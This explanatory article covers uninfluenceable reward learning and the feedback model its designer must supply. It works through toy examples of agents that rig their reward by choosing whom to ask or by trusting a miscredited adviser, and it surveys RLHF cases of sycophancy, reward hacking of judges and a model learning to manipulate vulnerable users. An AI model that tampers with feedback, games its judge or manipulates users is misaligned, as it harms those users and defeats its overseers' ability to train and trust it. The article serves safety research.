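# Uninfluenceable reward learning and the feedback model its designer must supply

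## What is an uninfluenceable reward learner, and what must its designer supply?

Uninfluenceable reward learning is a design for artificial agents that must learn what people want while already acting in the world. The agent treats the goal it should pursue as a hidden fact, and whatever people tell it or show it as evidence about that fact. Since nothing the agent does can change the fact, it gains nothing by pushing the evidence in a convenient direction. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by maximising a numerical score. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) formally defined the property in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which motives such an agent would and would not have. An earlier version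 of the second paper, published by Everitt and Hutter in 2019, covers the design's weak point more fully, which is that somebody has to tell the agent how human feedback comes about.

### Rewards, feedback and tampering

A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. A reward function assigns numbers to states or whole courses of events, and the agent searches for the policy (its rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward. Writing a good reward function is hard. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites the textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again.

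Many researchers therefore let the agent learn the reward function from people. A person might compare two of the agent's attempts, demonstrate the task, answer a question or switch the agent off. All of this is feedback, written D. The true reward, written Θ*, is the reward function the person wants the agent to pursue, and the agent never observes it directly.

An agent that is still learning while it acts can affect the source of its feedback. Tampering means acting on the process that produces reward or feedback in a way that breaks its link to the true reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the analogy of a bear whose trainer hands it fish for doing tricks. If the bear takes fish from the bucket itself, it gets the reward without doing the tricks. An AI system may be able to tamper by changing a number in computer memory or by influencing the opinion of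 a person who gives it feedback. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence people in this way, shifting users' moods to collect more likes. The vacuum cleaner isn't tampering, because it exploits a badly written reward function without changing it. A tampering agent changes the function, the information that reaches it or the feedback that trains it.

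### The child who asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a child who asks a parent for career advice. The child is unsure between two reward functions, R_B, which rewards becoming a banker, and R_D, which rewards becoming a doctor. Becoming a banker earns 10 points under R_B, and becoming a doctor earns 1 under R_D. The child adopts whichever career the parent names. If it knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask, so it asks its mother. It will do so even if asking her loses 1 point under both reward functions, because it still gets 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 from asking its father. It therefore takes a step that leaves it worse off whichever career is the right one.

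An agent can also steer the outcome by not asking. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid with money in one direction (10 points under R_B), a stethoscope in the other (1 point under R_D), a parent on either side and a penalty of 0.1 per turn. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. As long as the agent asked neither, its reward function stayed an even mixture of R_B and R_D, under which walking straight to the money was worth 4.9. The agent learned to do that and scored −0.1 on the correct reward function, R_D. A second agent, whose learning process the researchers had made uninfluenceable by a counterfactual method, went for the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

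Their definition of that property needs a little notation. A history h is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations. An environment μ is a complete account of how the world would respond to each action, including what each parent would answer. The prior ξ gives every possible environment a probability before the agent has seen anything. A learning process ρ takes a history and returns probabilities over reward functions, P(R | h, ρ). The process is uninfluenceable for the prior ξ if there exists some η, a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the environment alone, such that for every reward function R and every complete history h

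P(R | h, ρ) = P(R | h, η, ξ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ.

The formula splits learning into two factors. P(μ | h, ξ) is the agent's belief about which environment it is in, which its actions affect because they determine what it observes. P(R | η, μ) is the probability that R is the right reward function in that environment, and the agent's actions do not appear in it. An earlier online note, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, gives an informal version of the same idea, that the outcome of learning should depend only on an outside fact the agent cannot control.

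Armstrong and colleagues also define a weaker property. A process is unriggable for ξ if the reward function the agent ends up with, averaged over possible outcomes, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but so are some influenceable ones.

The child's case shows that a process can be unriggable without being uninfluenceable. If the prior ξ allows only two environments, one where both parents say "banker" and one where both say "doctor", the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent only reveals which environment the child is in. If ξ instead makes all four combinations of answers equally likely, each parent says "banker" with probability one half, so neither choice changes the odds and the process is unriggable. Yet no η fits it. In the environment where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor", the child's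 choice of parent determines what it learns. Asking the mother would make it certain of R_B and asking the father would make it certain of R_D, so η would have to assign probability 1 to both in the same environment.

The child follows the same rule in all these cases, and only the prior changes. Whether a learning process is uninfluenceable therefore depends on both the process and the beliefs about the world that its designer gives it.

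### Bayes' rule, the prior and the feedback model

Beliefs such as P(μ | h, ξ) come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. For a true reward Θ* and feedback D that arrives in situation S, the rule is

P(Θ* | D, S) ∝ P(Θ*) × P(D | Θ*, S).

P(Θ*) is the prior, the probability the agent gives each candidate for the true reward before any feedback. P(D | Θ*, S) is the feedback model, or likelihood. It is the probability of feedback D in situation S if Θ* were the true reward. The product is proportional (∝) to the posterior, the agent's probability for each candidate after the feedback. To get the posterior, the agent computes this product for every candidate and rescales the results to sum to one.

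Only the ratios in the feedback model matter. If two candidates start out equally probable and a user's remark is four times as probable under one as under the other, their posterior probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. A remark that is equally probable under both leaves them at 0.5 each, however emphatic it is.

No feedback model appears by name in the definition of Armstrong and colleagues, but ξ and η together contain one. Pick a candidate reward function, collect the environments in which η makes it the right one, weight them by ξ, and count how often people in those environments give each answer. In symbols,

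An uninfluenceable reward learner treats its reward parameter Θ* as dependent on the environment μ and not on its own actions, which can affect only what it learns about Θ*. Its designer must supply a prior ξ over environments and a distribution η over Θ* given each environment. Together they determine the feedback model, which is the probability of the reward data D given Θ* and the states S: P(D | Θ*, S) = Σ P(D | μ, S) P(μ | Θ*), where the sum is over environments μ and P(μ | Θ*) ∝ P(μ | ξ) P(Θ* | η, μ).

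In the version where the parents always agree, η makes whatever they say correct. A designer who adopts that prior in effect assumes that both parents are perfectly reliable.

### The direct learning agent

Everitt and colleagues call an agent that learns in this Bayesian way a direct learning agent. An ordinary reinforcement learner optimises the reward output by its implemented reward function, a program that feedback, honest or not, may have altered. The direct learning agent instead optimises R(S; Θ*), the reward that the true reward function assigns to the state of the world. This reward does not depend on feedback, and the agent may finish its task without knowing how well it did. The approach goes back to the cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a human knows the reward function and a robot does not, but the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward.

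Everitt and colleagues analyze the agent's motives with causal influence diagrams, graphs in which arrows run from causes to effects among the agent's actions, the states of the world, the feedback and the rewards. An agent can have a motive to change some item only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that item, to a reward. For an ordinary learner, one such chain runs from action to feedback to implemented reward function to reward, which gives it a motive to tamper. For the direct learning agent, every chain from feedback to reward passes through the agent's own later actions, so feedback can raise its reward only by helping it choose better. Its only motive for affecting feedback is therefore to make the feedback more informative about Θ*.

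This argument depends on three assumptions, one of which is that feedback affects the world only through the agent. If other people can read the feedback and act on it, as they do with a published rating, the agent may have reasons to influence it that have nothing to do with learning.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the true reward does not itself affect events in the world, so feedback gives information only about the reward. This assumption is doubtful wherever people act on their own wishes. For example, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that shoes in a neat row by the door are evidence of what somebody wants, because somebody put them there. When people's wishes affect the world in this way, feedback about those wishes also helps predict what people will do next, and an agent could seek feedback for that purpose.

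The remaining assumption is that the reward does not depend on the feedback itself. This would be false if the user enjoyed giving praise for its own sake, because the agent could then increase the reward by eliciting praise.

Even with all of them in place, the agent may seek information in unwelcome ways. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn their preferences faster. Their guarantee rules out steering the answer, but an interrogation need not steer it.

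Everitt and colleagues call a process "uninfluenceable" if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process "unriggable" and reserve "uninfluenceable" for processes that meet a stricter standard. The direct learner meets that standard too, as Armstrong and colleagues confirm for the 2019 version of the design.

### The expert and the fool

Everitt and Hutter's 2019 version includes a small worked example. A user wants the agent to gather either rocks or diamonds, each with prior probability one half. The agent can try to gather a rock, which always succeeds, or a diamond, which succeeds one time in four. It can also ask one of two people what the user wants. The expert tells the truth, and the fool always says "rock". The episode starts with an answer from the expert, and the agent then has two actions left.

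Suppose the user wants diamonds and the expert has said so. An ordinary learner earns 1 point whenever what it gathers matches the latest feedback. Two attempts at a diamond earn it 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 points on average. If it instead uses its first action to ask the fool, the latest feedback becomes "rock", and its second action gathers a rock for a guaranteed 1 point. So it asks the fool, much as the child asked its mother.

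The direct learning agent earns 1 point only when what it gathers matches Θ*, and it uses a feedback model to interpret each answer. The correct model for this small environment is as follows.

| Who answers | Probability of "rock" if the user wants rocks | Probability of "rock" if the user wants diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 0 |
| Fool | 1 | 1 |

After the expert says "diamond", the candidate "rocks" has weight ½ × 0 = 0 and the candidate "diamonds" has weight ½ × 1 = ½, so the agent is certain that "diamonds" is correct. If it then asks the fool and hears "rock", Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by 1, so the agent's beliefs don't change. Asking the fool and then gathering a rock is worth 0, while two attempts at a diamond are worth 0.5.

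No evidence can shift a probability of 1, but the fool's answer also leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged when the agent is uncertain. Suppose the expert has a one in ten chance of error, so the agent puts 0.9 on diamonds after hearing "diamond". The fool's "rock" multiplies both 0.9 and 0.1 by 1, so the agent still puts 0.9 on diamonds. The answer has no effect because the two entries in the fool's row of the table are equal. If the designer had copied the expert's row into the fool's by mistake, the fool's answer would have counted as evidence.

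With the same numbers, the agent has a reason to seek information. Suppose it starts with no answer from anyone and has n actions. Without advice, its best plan is to gather rocks every time, which is worth 0.5 per action, or 0.5n in total. If it first asks the truthful expert, then half the time it will gather rocks, which always succeeds, and half the time it will try for diamonds, which succeeds one time in four. That averages 0.625 on each of the remaining n − 1 actions, so asking the expert is better when n is greater than 5. Asking the fool is never better, because it uses up an action and provides no information.

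Everitt and Hutter state the general fact behind this as an equation. For any policy π,

E[P(Θ* = θ | S, D) | π] = P(Θ* = θ),

where S and D now stand for all the states and feedback of the whole episode. The posterior probability of each candidate θ, averaged over everything the agent might see, equals its prior probability. Consulting the truthful expert will move the agent from 0.5 to either 1 or 0, with equal chances, and the average is 0.5. Consulting the fool leaves it at 0.5. No policy has an expected drift towards rocks, which are the easier goal. The average, however, is taken with the agent's own probabilities, the feedback model among them, so the equation would hold just as well for an agent whose table was wrong.

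### Why the designer must write the feedback model

An agent in this world could learn for itself that diamonds are hard to get, because it sees its attempts and their results, and after enough of them it could estimate the success rate of one in four. It could not learn the table of expert and fool this way. To estimate how often a person says "rock" when the user wants diamonds, the agent would need cases in which it could see both the answer and what the user wanted, but it only ever sees the answer. A long run of "rock" is equally consistent with a truthful adviser whose user wants rocks and with the fool.

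Everitt and Hutter (2019) and Everitt and colleagues (2021) conclude that the designer must specify the feedback model, because Θ* is unobserved and the agent therefore cannot learn the feedback model from data within its own model of the world. They add that the inference of Θ* is highly sensitive to both the prior and the feedback model, though Everitt and Hutter otherwise call the design's incentives excellent in the 2019 version.

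The designer must supply a feedback model that covers every situation S in which feedback might arrive, including situations the agent itself creates. Everitt and Hutter consider the way feedback depends on Θ* usually clear, since a user who prefers diamonds will tend to pick up diamonds. They expect the dependence on S to be harder to specify, because the model must describe whatever the agent may have done to the person or channel providing the feedback. Armstrong and colleagues describe a related requirement that even for the rule "ask a parent", the designer must define "asking" and "parent" in advance.

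The usual way to fill in the feedback model is to assume that people are Boltzmann-rational: they choose options with probability proportional to exp(β × value), so that better options are likelier but errors occur. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe earlier work on learning from demonstrations that models the human like this, as a "noisily expert" actor. Jeon and colleagues turned the assumption into a general recipe. The designer lists the options the person had, translates each into something the robot could do, and sets

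P(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where c is the option the person chose, r is a candidate reward function, and the sum runs over all the options c′ that were open to the person. The number β measures how reliable the person is. In a choice between two options whose rewards differ by 1, the person picks the better one 50% of the time if β is 0, about 73% if β is 1 and about 95% if β is 3. Comparisons and demonstrations fit the recipe directly. Switching the robot off fits too, because the person could have done nothing, and the choice to intervene is evidence that the robot was about to do something bad.

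Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this recipe the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, and notes that it underlies how developers train language models on people's comparisons of two answers. Pitis also proves that it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms. The central one is that the odds between two options should not depend on what other options are available. But Pitis offers the axioms as a standard for how an artificial agent ought to choose, so the proof is not evidence that people choose this way. There is reason to think they often do not. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β treats every departure from the person's real preferences as uniform random noise, whereas biases such as anchoring on a first impression push judgments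 in a consistent direction.

Tampered feedback departs further from the assumption. Everitt and colleagues note that a Boltzmann-rational model does not describe data the agent has tampered with, because corrupted feedback need not be even approximately rational. For any β above zero, the model makes "rock" a likelier answer when the user wants rocks than when the user wants diamonds, but the fool says "rock" in both cases. A designer who already knows about the fool could repair this by setting β to zero whenever the fool is answering. Every answer is then equally probable under every candidate reward, so the agent ignores the fool. If the agent has pressed or deceived its user into naming the worse option, the worse option is the likelier answer, and no β of zero or more can represent that.

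## What does the learner do when its feedback model is wrong?

### One rule under three priors

As the case of the child and its parents showed, whether a learning process is uninfluenceable depends on the agent's beliefs. The definition does not include the agent's actual world. Armstrong and colleagues give the child a third set of beliefs, in the last row below, which makes its rule riggable because the expected result now depends on whom it asks.

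| What the child believes about its parents | Status of the rule |
|---|---|
| They agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but not uninfluenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

Suppose the child holds the belief in the top row but the bottom row is true. Its learning is uninfluenceable by definition, and it has no motive to prefer one parent to the other. Yet its career depends only on which parent it asks. If its mother is in the next room and its father is at work, it asks her, becomes a banker and has no doubt that this is right. If it later asks its father too, it will hear an answer that its beliefs had ruled out. Both environments it thought possible would then have probability zero, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

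An unriggable process can go wrong even when the agent's beliefs are accurate. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess on a side chosen by a coin flip. It is supposed to be rewarded when its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and ends up with the wrong reward function in every game.

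Full uninfluenceability does not guarantee accuracy. A learner that ignores all feedback is uninfluenceable because its η assigns each reward function a probability that does not depend on the environment, so its beliefs never change. If it starts out undecided between banking and medicine, it will still be undecided after a thousand honest answers.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same optimal behaviour, as long as the set of environments is large enough. For the child in the middle row, they construct an η in which the right reward function is 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D if both parents would say "banker", 1.5 R_D − 0.5 R_B if both would say "doctor", and an even mixture of R_B and R_D if they would disagree. A child who hears "banker" from its mother does not know whether its father would agree, and the average of the two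 remaining candidates is R_B. So the child behaves as before, and its process now meets the definition of uninfluenceable. But this η absurdly implies that parents who both recommend banking want their child to lose points for becoming a doctor. The definition allows this because it requires only that some η fits the process, whether or not that η is true.

### The fool with the expert's record

In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and Hutter describe a feedback model that treats the expert and the fool as equally credible. They expect the agent to ask both and average their answers, and they warn that even a perfect Bayesian can become over-confident in a wrong reward. They give no figures for this case, so the figures below come from an adaptation of their example.

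The prior, the rewards and the success rates (100% for rocks, 25% for diamonds) are unchanged, and the fool still always says "rock", but the expert now gives the right answer only 90% of the time. The designer's feedback model describes the expert correctly but assigns the fool the same 90% accuracy.

| Answers the agent has heard | P(rocks) with the correct model | P(rocks) with the wrong model |
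|---|---|---|
| "Rock" from the fool | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| "Rock" from the fool, three times | 0.5 | 0.9986 |
| "Diamond" from the expert | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Diamond" from the expert, "rock" from the fool | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| "Diamond" from the expert, "rock" from the fool twice | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Under the wrong model, each "rock" multiplies the odds on rocks by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each "diamond" divides them by 9. The agent's belief therefore depends on the margin between the two counts rather than on the average answer, and each question it asks the fool adds to one of the counts. The wrong model also treats his answers as independent. That would be an error even for an adviser who was right 90% of the time, if he repeated the same answer each time he was asked. Three identical answers from such an adviser justify a probability of 0.9, but the model would give 0.9986.

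The agent does not predict this. Its model implies that the fool will say "rock" half the time and "diamond" half the time, which would leave its probability for rocks at 0.9 or 0.1, an average of 0.5. It expects the same average from the expert. Everitt and Hutter's equation, in which the average posterior equals the prior, therefore holds in the agent's calculations. In reality, the expert's answers do produce an average of 0.5, but the fool's answer always produces 0.9, so the process is riggable even though the agent calculates that it is unriggable.

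### Relying on the fool and seeking him out

How this error affects behaviour depends on how the agent chooses its actions. One kind of agent is a planner, which predicts the results of each action with the same model it uses to interpret answers. Suppose it may ask one question and then make one attempt. After "rock" it will gather a rock, an attempt it values at 0.9. After "diamond" it will try for a diamond, an attempt it values at 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. It assigns equal probability to the two answers, so it values asking at (0.9 + 0.225)/2 = 0.5625, compared with 0.5 for gathering a rock without asking.

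That is the right value for asking the expert. The planner assigns the same value to asking the fool, which is actually worth 0.5, no more than gathering a rock without asking. Users who want diamonds bear the whole loss. They get 0.225 on average with the expert's advice and nothing with the fool's.

The planner asks whichever adviser is nearer and relies on the answer, even if that adviser is the fool. Since it can't tell good advice from bad, it may spoil good advice it already has. Suppose the expert has said "diamond" and the planner has five actions left. Five attempts at a diamond are worth 5 × 0.225 = 1.125. A second opinion uses one action, but the planner calculates that it would raise the value of each of the four remaining attempts to 0.2925, for a total of 1.17. So it asks again. If the fool is nearer and says "rock", the planner's probability for rocks returns to 0.5, and it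 spends its last four actions gathering rocks. Because the expert was 90% likely to be right, those rocks are worth 0.1 each, or 0.4 in total.

A planner with a wrong feedback model can also seek out a corrupted source because it expects the source to be informative. If the designer had credited the fool with 99% accuracy, the planner would value asking him at about 0.62 and would walk past the expert to do so. It would be seeking information, with no preference for what he might say. The direct learning agent's only motive for affecting feedback is to make it more informative, and it uses its feedback model to judge what is informative. If that model rated answers under interrogation as especially truthful, the agent would have a reason to interrogate its user and would then believe what the frightened user told it.

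An agent that learns by trial and error tries out policies in the real environment and keeps those that score best. Since nobody can observe Θ*, something else has to supply the score, and an obvious choice is the agent's own posterior. A gathered rock then earns the current probability that the user wants rocks. Asking the fool and gathering a rock scores 0.9 every time, while asking the expert and following the advice scores 0.5625 on average. The agent will therefore learn to prefer the fool, although his advice is really worth only 0.5. If episodes are long, it will learn to ask him several times before starting work, because three answers raise the score of every later rock to 0.9986.

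The trained agent again has a motive to tamper, even if it does not understand that the fool is a fool, because training exposes it to the answers he really gives. It behaves like the child who knows what its mother will say. The planner lacked this motive because it predicted the fool's answers with the wrong model.

The size of the motive depends on how hard the less convenient goal is. If a diamond attempt succeeds with probability s, the fool's advantage in score over the expert is 0.45 × (1 − s), as long as s is high enough for the agent to act on the expert's "diamond". At s = 0.25 the advantage is about 0.34. At s = 1 it is zero, because diamonds are then as easy as rocks and the agent gains nothing from hearing "rock".

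A planner can acquire the same motive if it learns from experience to predict answers but still interprets them with the designer's fixed table. Suppose it has watched the fool often enough to predict that he will always say "rock". It can then work out in advance that visiting him will produce 0.9, and plan accordingly. This agent is not a consistent Bayesian, because it predicts answers with one model and draws conclusions from them with another. But any design that combines a learned model of the world with a hand-written feedback model runs this risk.

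### Where more feedback leads

More feedback may not correct the error. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior becomes confined to a set of hypotheses. This set contains only the true hypothesis when the model is correct, but it may contain several when the model is wrong, and the posterior may never converge on one of them. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extended this kind of result to infinite-dimensional models, showing that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses closest to the truth among those the prior allows.

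Statisticians measure closeness here by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)),

where P(y) is the real probability of observation y, Q(y) is its probability under the hypothesis, and the sum runs over all possible observations. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the hypothesis does worse at predicting what really happens.

The fool says "rock" with probability 1. The wrong model gives that answer a probability of 0.9 if the user wants rocks and 0.1 if the user wants diamonds, so the divergences are log(1/0.9), about 0.11, and log(1/0.1), about 2.30. They differ by log 9, so the odds on rocks grow ninefold with each answer. Neither hypothesis describes the fool correctly, but the rocks hypothesis is less wrong, so the agent's odds on it grow without limit.

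A long run of identical answers doesn't alert the agent to the wrong model either. If the user wants rocks, that model gives ten "rocks" in a row a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is not unusually low. Even if the run were very unlikely under every hypothesis, Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, so the agent could not use it to reject them all.

Berk's theorem assumes that the learner's actions do not affect what it observes, which is false for an agent that chooses whom to ask. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, extended the result to cover such agents. They had economic cases in mind, such as a seller who estimates demand with the wrong kind of curve while setting the prices that generate the data. They show that in the long run the learner's beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses that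 are closest to the truth given how often it has taken each action. Beliefs affect actions, actions affect the data, and in some cases the learner's behaviour never settles.

What the agent with two advisers comes to believe depends on how often it asks each of them. Suppose the user wants diamonds and the agent keeps asking questions, sending a share q of them to the fool. Each answer from the fool adds log 9 to the log-odds on rocks. Each answer from the expert subtracts 0.8 × log 9 on average, since he says "diamond" nine times out of ten and "rock" once. The two balance when q = 0.8 × (1 − q), which gives q = 4/9. The agent becomes certain of diamonds, which is correct, if fewer than four in nine questions go to the fool, and certain of rocks if more do. The planner considers the two advisers equally good, so the share depends on which of them is easier to reach. With unlimited feedback,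 then, an agent whose learning is uninfluenceable according to its own feedback model can become certain of either conclusion, depending on where the advisers are.

A learner can even become very confident in one hypothesis when the truth favors none of them. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, discussed below, treats a model as correctly specified if it matches the truth exactly, but a model that doesn't may miss by the same amount in either direction. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives the example of a model in which the probability of one of two outcomes can only be 0.2 or 0.8. If the data come from a fair coin, both values are equally wrong. Every head multiplies the odds on 0.8 by four and every tail divides them by four. After 55 heads and 45 tails, even odds on 0.8 become about a million to one (4¹⁰), and more than a third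 of all runs of 100 tosses are at least that uneven in one direction or the other. In this example the problem disappears if the model also includes all the values between 0.2 and 0.8. The equivalent for a feedback model would be to have the agent estimate each source's reliability.

In *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), a paper in economic theory, a model is correct only if a single hypothesis matches the real probabilities for every action the learner can take. For a feedback model, these actions include questioning anyone the agent could reach, in any condition the agent could put them in. If the model describes one adviser wrongly, the whole model is misspecified, though the error does no harm until the agent consults him.

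The theorems also don't establish how far the winning hypothesis is from the true reward, because they measure closeness only by how well a hypothesis predicts feedback. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. The hypothesis that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A hypothesis that includes the goal should do better, but a small mistake about how the person plans could push its accuracy below 99%, and the learner would then favour the wrong reward.

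Another calculation involves no lying or tampering. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, and she puts it off until the last one. A learner has to infer how much finishing matters to her, given that a day's work costs her 1 point. Its model wrongly assumes that she is rational apart from random noise of unknown size, much like the Boltzmann model. A rational person who cared about the task would do it on the first day, so after six days of waiting the learner is very confident that Alice doesn't care. When she finishes on day nine, the learner can explain the whole sequence only as a lot of noise, so it discards nearly everything it has seen and its estimate jumps back to roughly where it started. A second learner, whose model allows that Alice may give too much weight to the present, never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

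### Both failures in trained systems

Language models trained on human feedback are not direct learning agents and keep no posterior over the true reward, but their training does depend on a feedback model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's comparisons of two answers, fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model to score well on it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the standard formula for fitting the reward model implicitly assumes that everyone compares answers by the same probability rule. In practice people differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Ignoring these differences, a larger-scale version of the designer's mistake with the fool, can bias the reward model.

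RLHF can combine the two failures. The reward model is fitted by taking the comparisons at face value, as the planner does with the nearest adviser. The language model then learns by trial and error to produce whatever scores well. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth, seems to arise in this way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views. The reward model can absorb this bias, and training the language model can then amplify it. According to a formal result summarised in the same paper, the direction in which training shifts sycophancy depends on whether agreement with the user tends to go with a higher learned reward among the answers the language model already gives.

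*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised version of RLHF, with unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, and traces the sycophancy to the preferences rather than to errors in fitting the reward model. Berk's theorem would predict this, since more comparisons of the same kind make the reward model match the biased preferences more closely. Real systems have finite data and approximate training.

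*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result about getting AI systems to report honestly what they know. In its setting, an agent answers a question, such as whether some code is correct, and an evaluator gives feedback based on their own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the pattern of those mistakes is learnable, every agent that is capable enough learns to answer as the evaluator would, mistakes included, instead of honestly. The fool's mistakes are highly learnable. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make them in other situations, training may produce either an honest agent or one that imitates the evaluator, because both do equally well in training.

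The clearest case of a trained system that seeks out corruptible feedback is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed problems such as drug use as they might with a therapist, and some gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the habit. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encouraged their habits, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Unlike the agent with the fool, this model could not choose whom to ask, but it could treat users with corruptible ratings differently.

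The researchers deliberately built in those cues by having another language model write the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent, so the experiment does not show how easily a model would find such people in real life. It does show that a small minority of them is enough for a model to learn the harmful behaviour. Attempts to fix the problem only partly worked. Mixing in safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, and using another language model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues attribute the problem to imperfect feedback and expect other training methods to produce it too.

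*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes language models trained to hold realistic conversations, with a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as the judge. As an unintended result, the trained models began to write implausibly long replies, repeat what the other speaker had just said, and offer several alternative lines of dialogue in parentheses. Filters and a length-based measure stopped some of these tricks, but others appeared. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge. That judge was too expensive to use in training, so the comparison does not show whether models trained against it would have found weaknesses in it too.

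A learner does not always exploit a flaw in its judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems, using other language models as judges that accept certain kinds of worthless answer as correct. The paper defines each kind's exposure as the rate at which the untrained policy produced it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the kind of answer the policy exploited first had the highest exposure, but it was the kind the judge accepted most readily in only six. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. Of two closely related judges, the policy exploited the more accurate one in all three hard-problem runs and the less accurate one in only one.

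These results fit the example of the expert and the fool. An agent that learns by trial and error finds out how much reward it gets from asking the fool only if it sometimes asks him. Lyu and colleagues planted the worthless answers in an earlier stage of training, and control runs without this step showed no exploitation. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, just as the fool's advantage disappears when diamonds are easy to get. On hard problems, the policy seldom earned a reward honestly, and an accepted trick was often the only success in its group.

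## Can the feedback model be learned from data instead?

The planner with the expert and the fool went wrong because the designer's table credited the fool with the expert's record. The designer can't fix this by leaving the records out of the table and having the agent estimate both the true reward and each adviser's reliability from the answers. Everitt and Hutter ruled that approach out because the agent never observes the true reward, and a small calculation shows how it fails.

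### Two advisers of unknown reliability

The numbers in this calculation are invented for illustration. As before, the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. The expert always says "diamond" and the fool always says "rock". The agent doesn't know how reliable either of them is, so it independently gives each one a 50% chance of being right 90% of the time and a 50% chance of being right 10% of the time.

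The expert's first answer gives the agent no information. If the user wants diamonds, the probability of hearing "diamond" is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, and if the user wants rocks it is also 0.5. After ten answers from each adviser, the agent sees that each is consistent and that they contradict each other, so one of them is almost certainly reliable and the other is almost certainly wrong most of the time. That leaves two possibilities, depending on which adviser is the reliable one.

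| The user wants | The expert is right | The fool is right | Probability of these 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | 90% of the time | 10% of the time | 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 |
| Rocks | 10% of the time | 90% of the time | 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 |

Both accounts fit the answers equally well, so the agent's probability for diamonds is still 0.5, and another thousand answers would not change it.

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the given kind would determine it. It is not identifiable if two hypotheses that disagree about it give the same probability to every possible set of data. Bayes' rule shows why more data cannot help in that case. For two hypotheses h₁ and h₂,

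P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = P(h₁) / P(h₂) × P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂).

If the last ratio is 1 for every possible D, the odds between the two hypotheses stay at their prior value.

The designer can break the tie by stating an opinion, for example by giving the expert an 80% chance of being the reliable kind and leaving the fool at 50%.

| Answers from each adviser | P(diamonds) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.793 |
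| 3 | 0.799 |
| Any larger number | Closer to 0.8, never above it |

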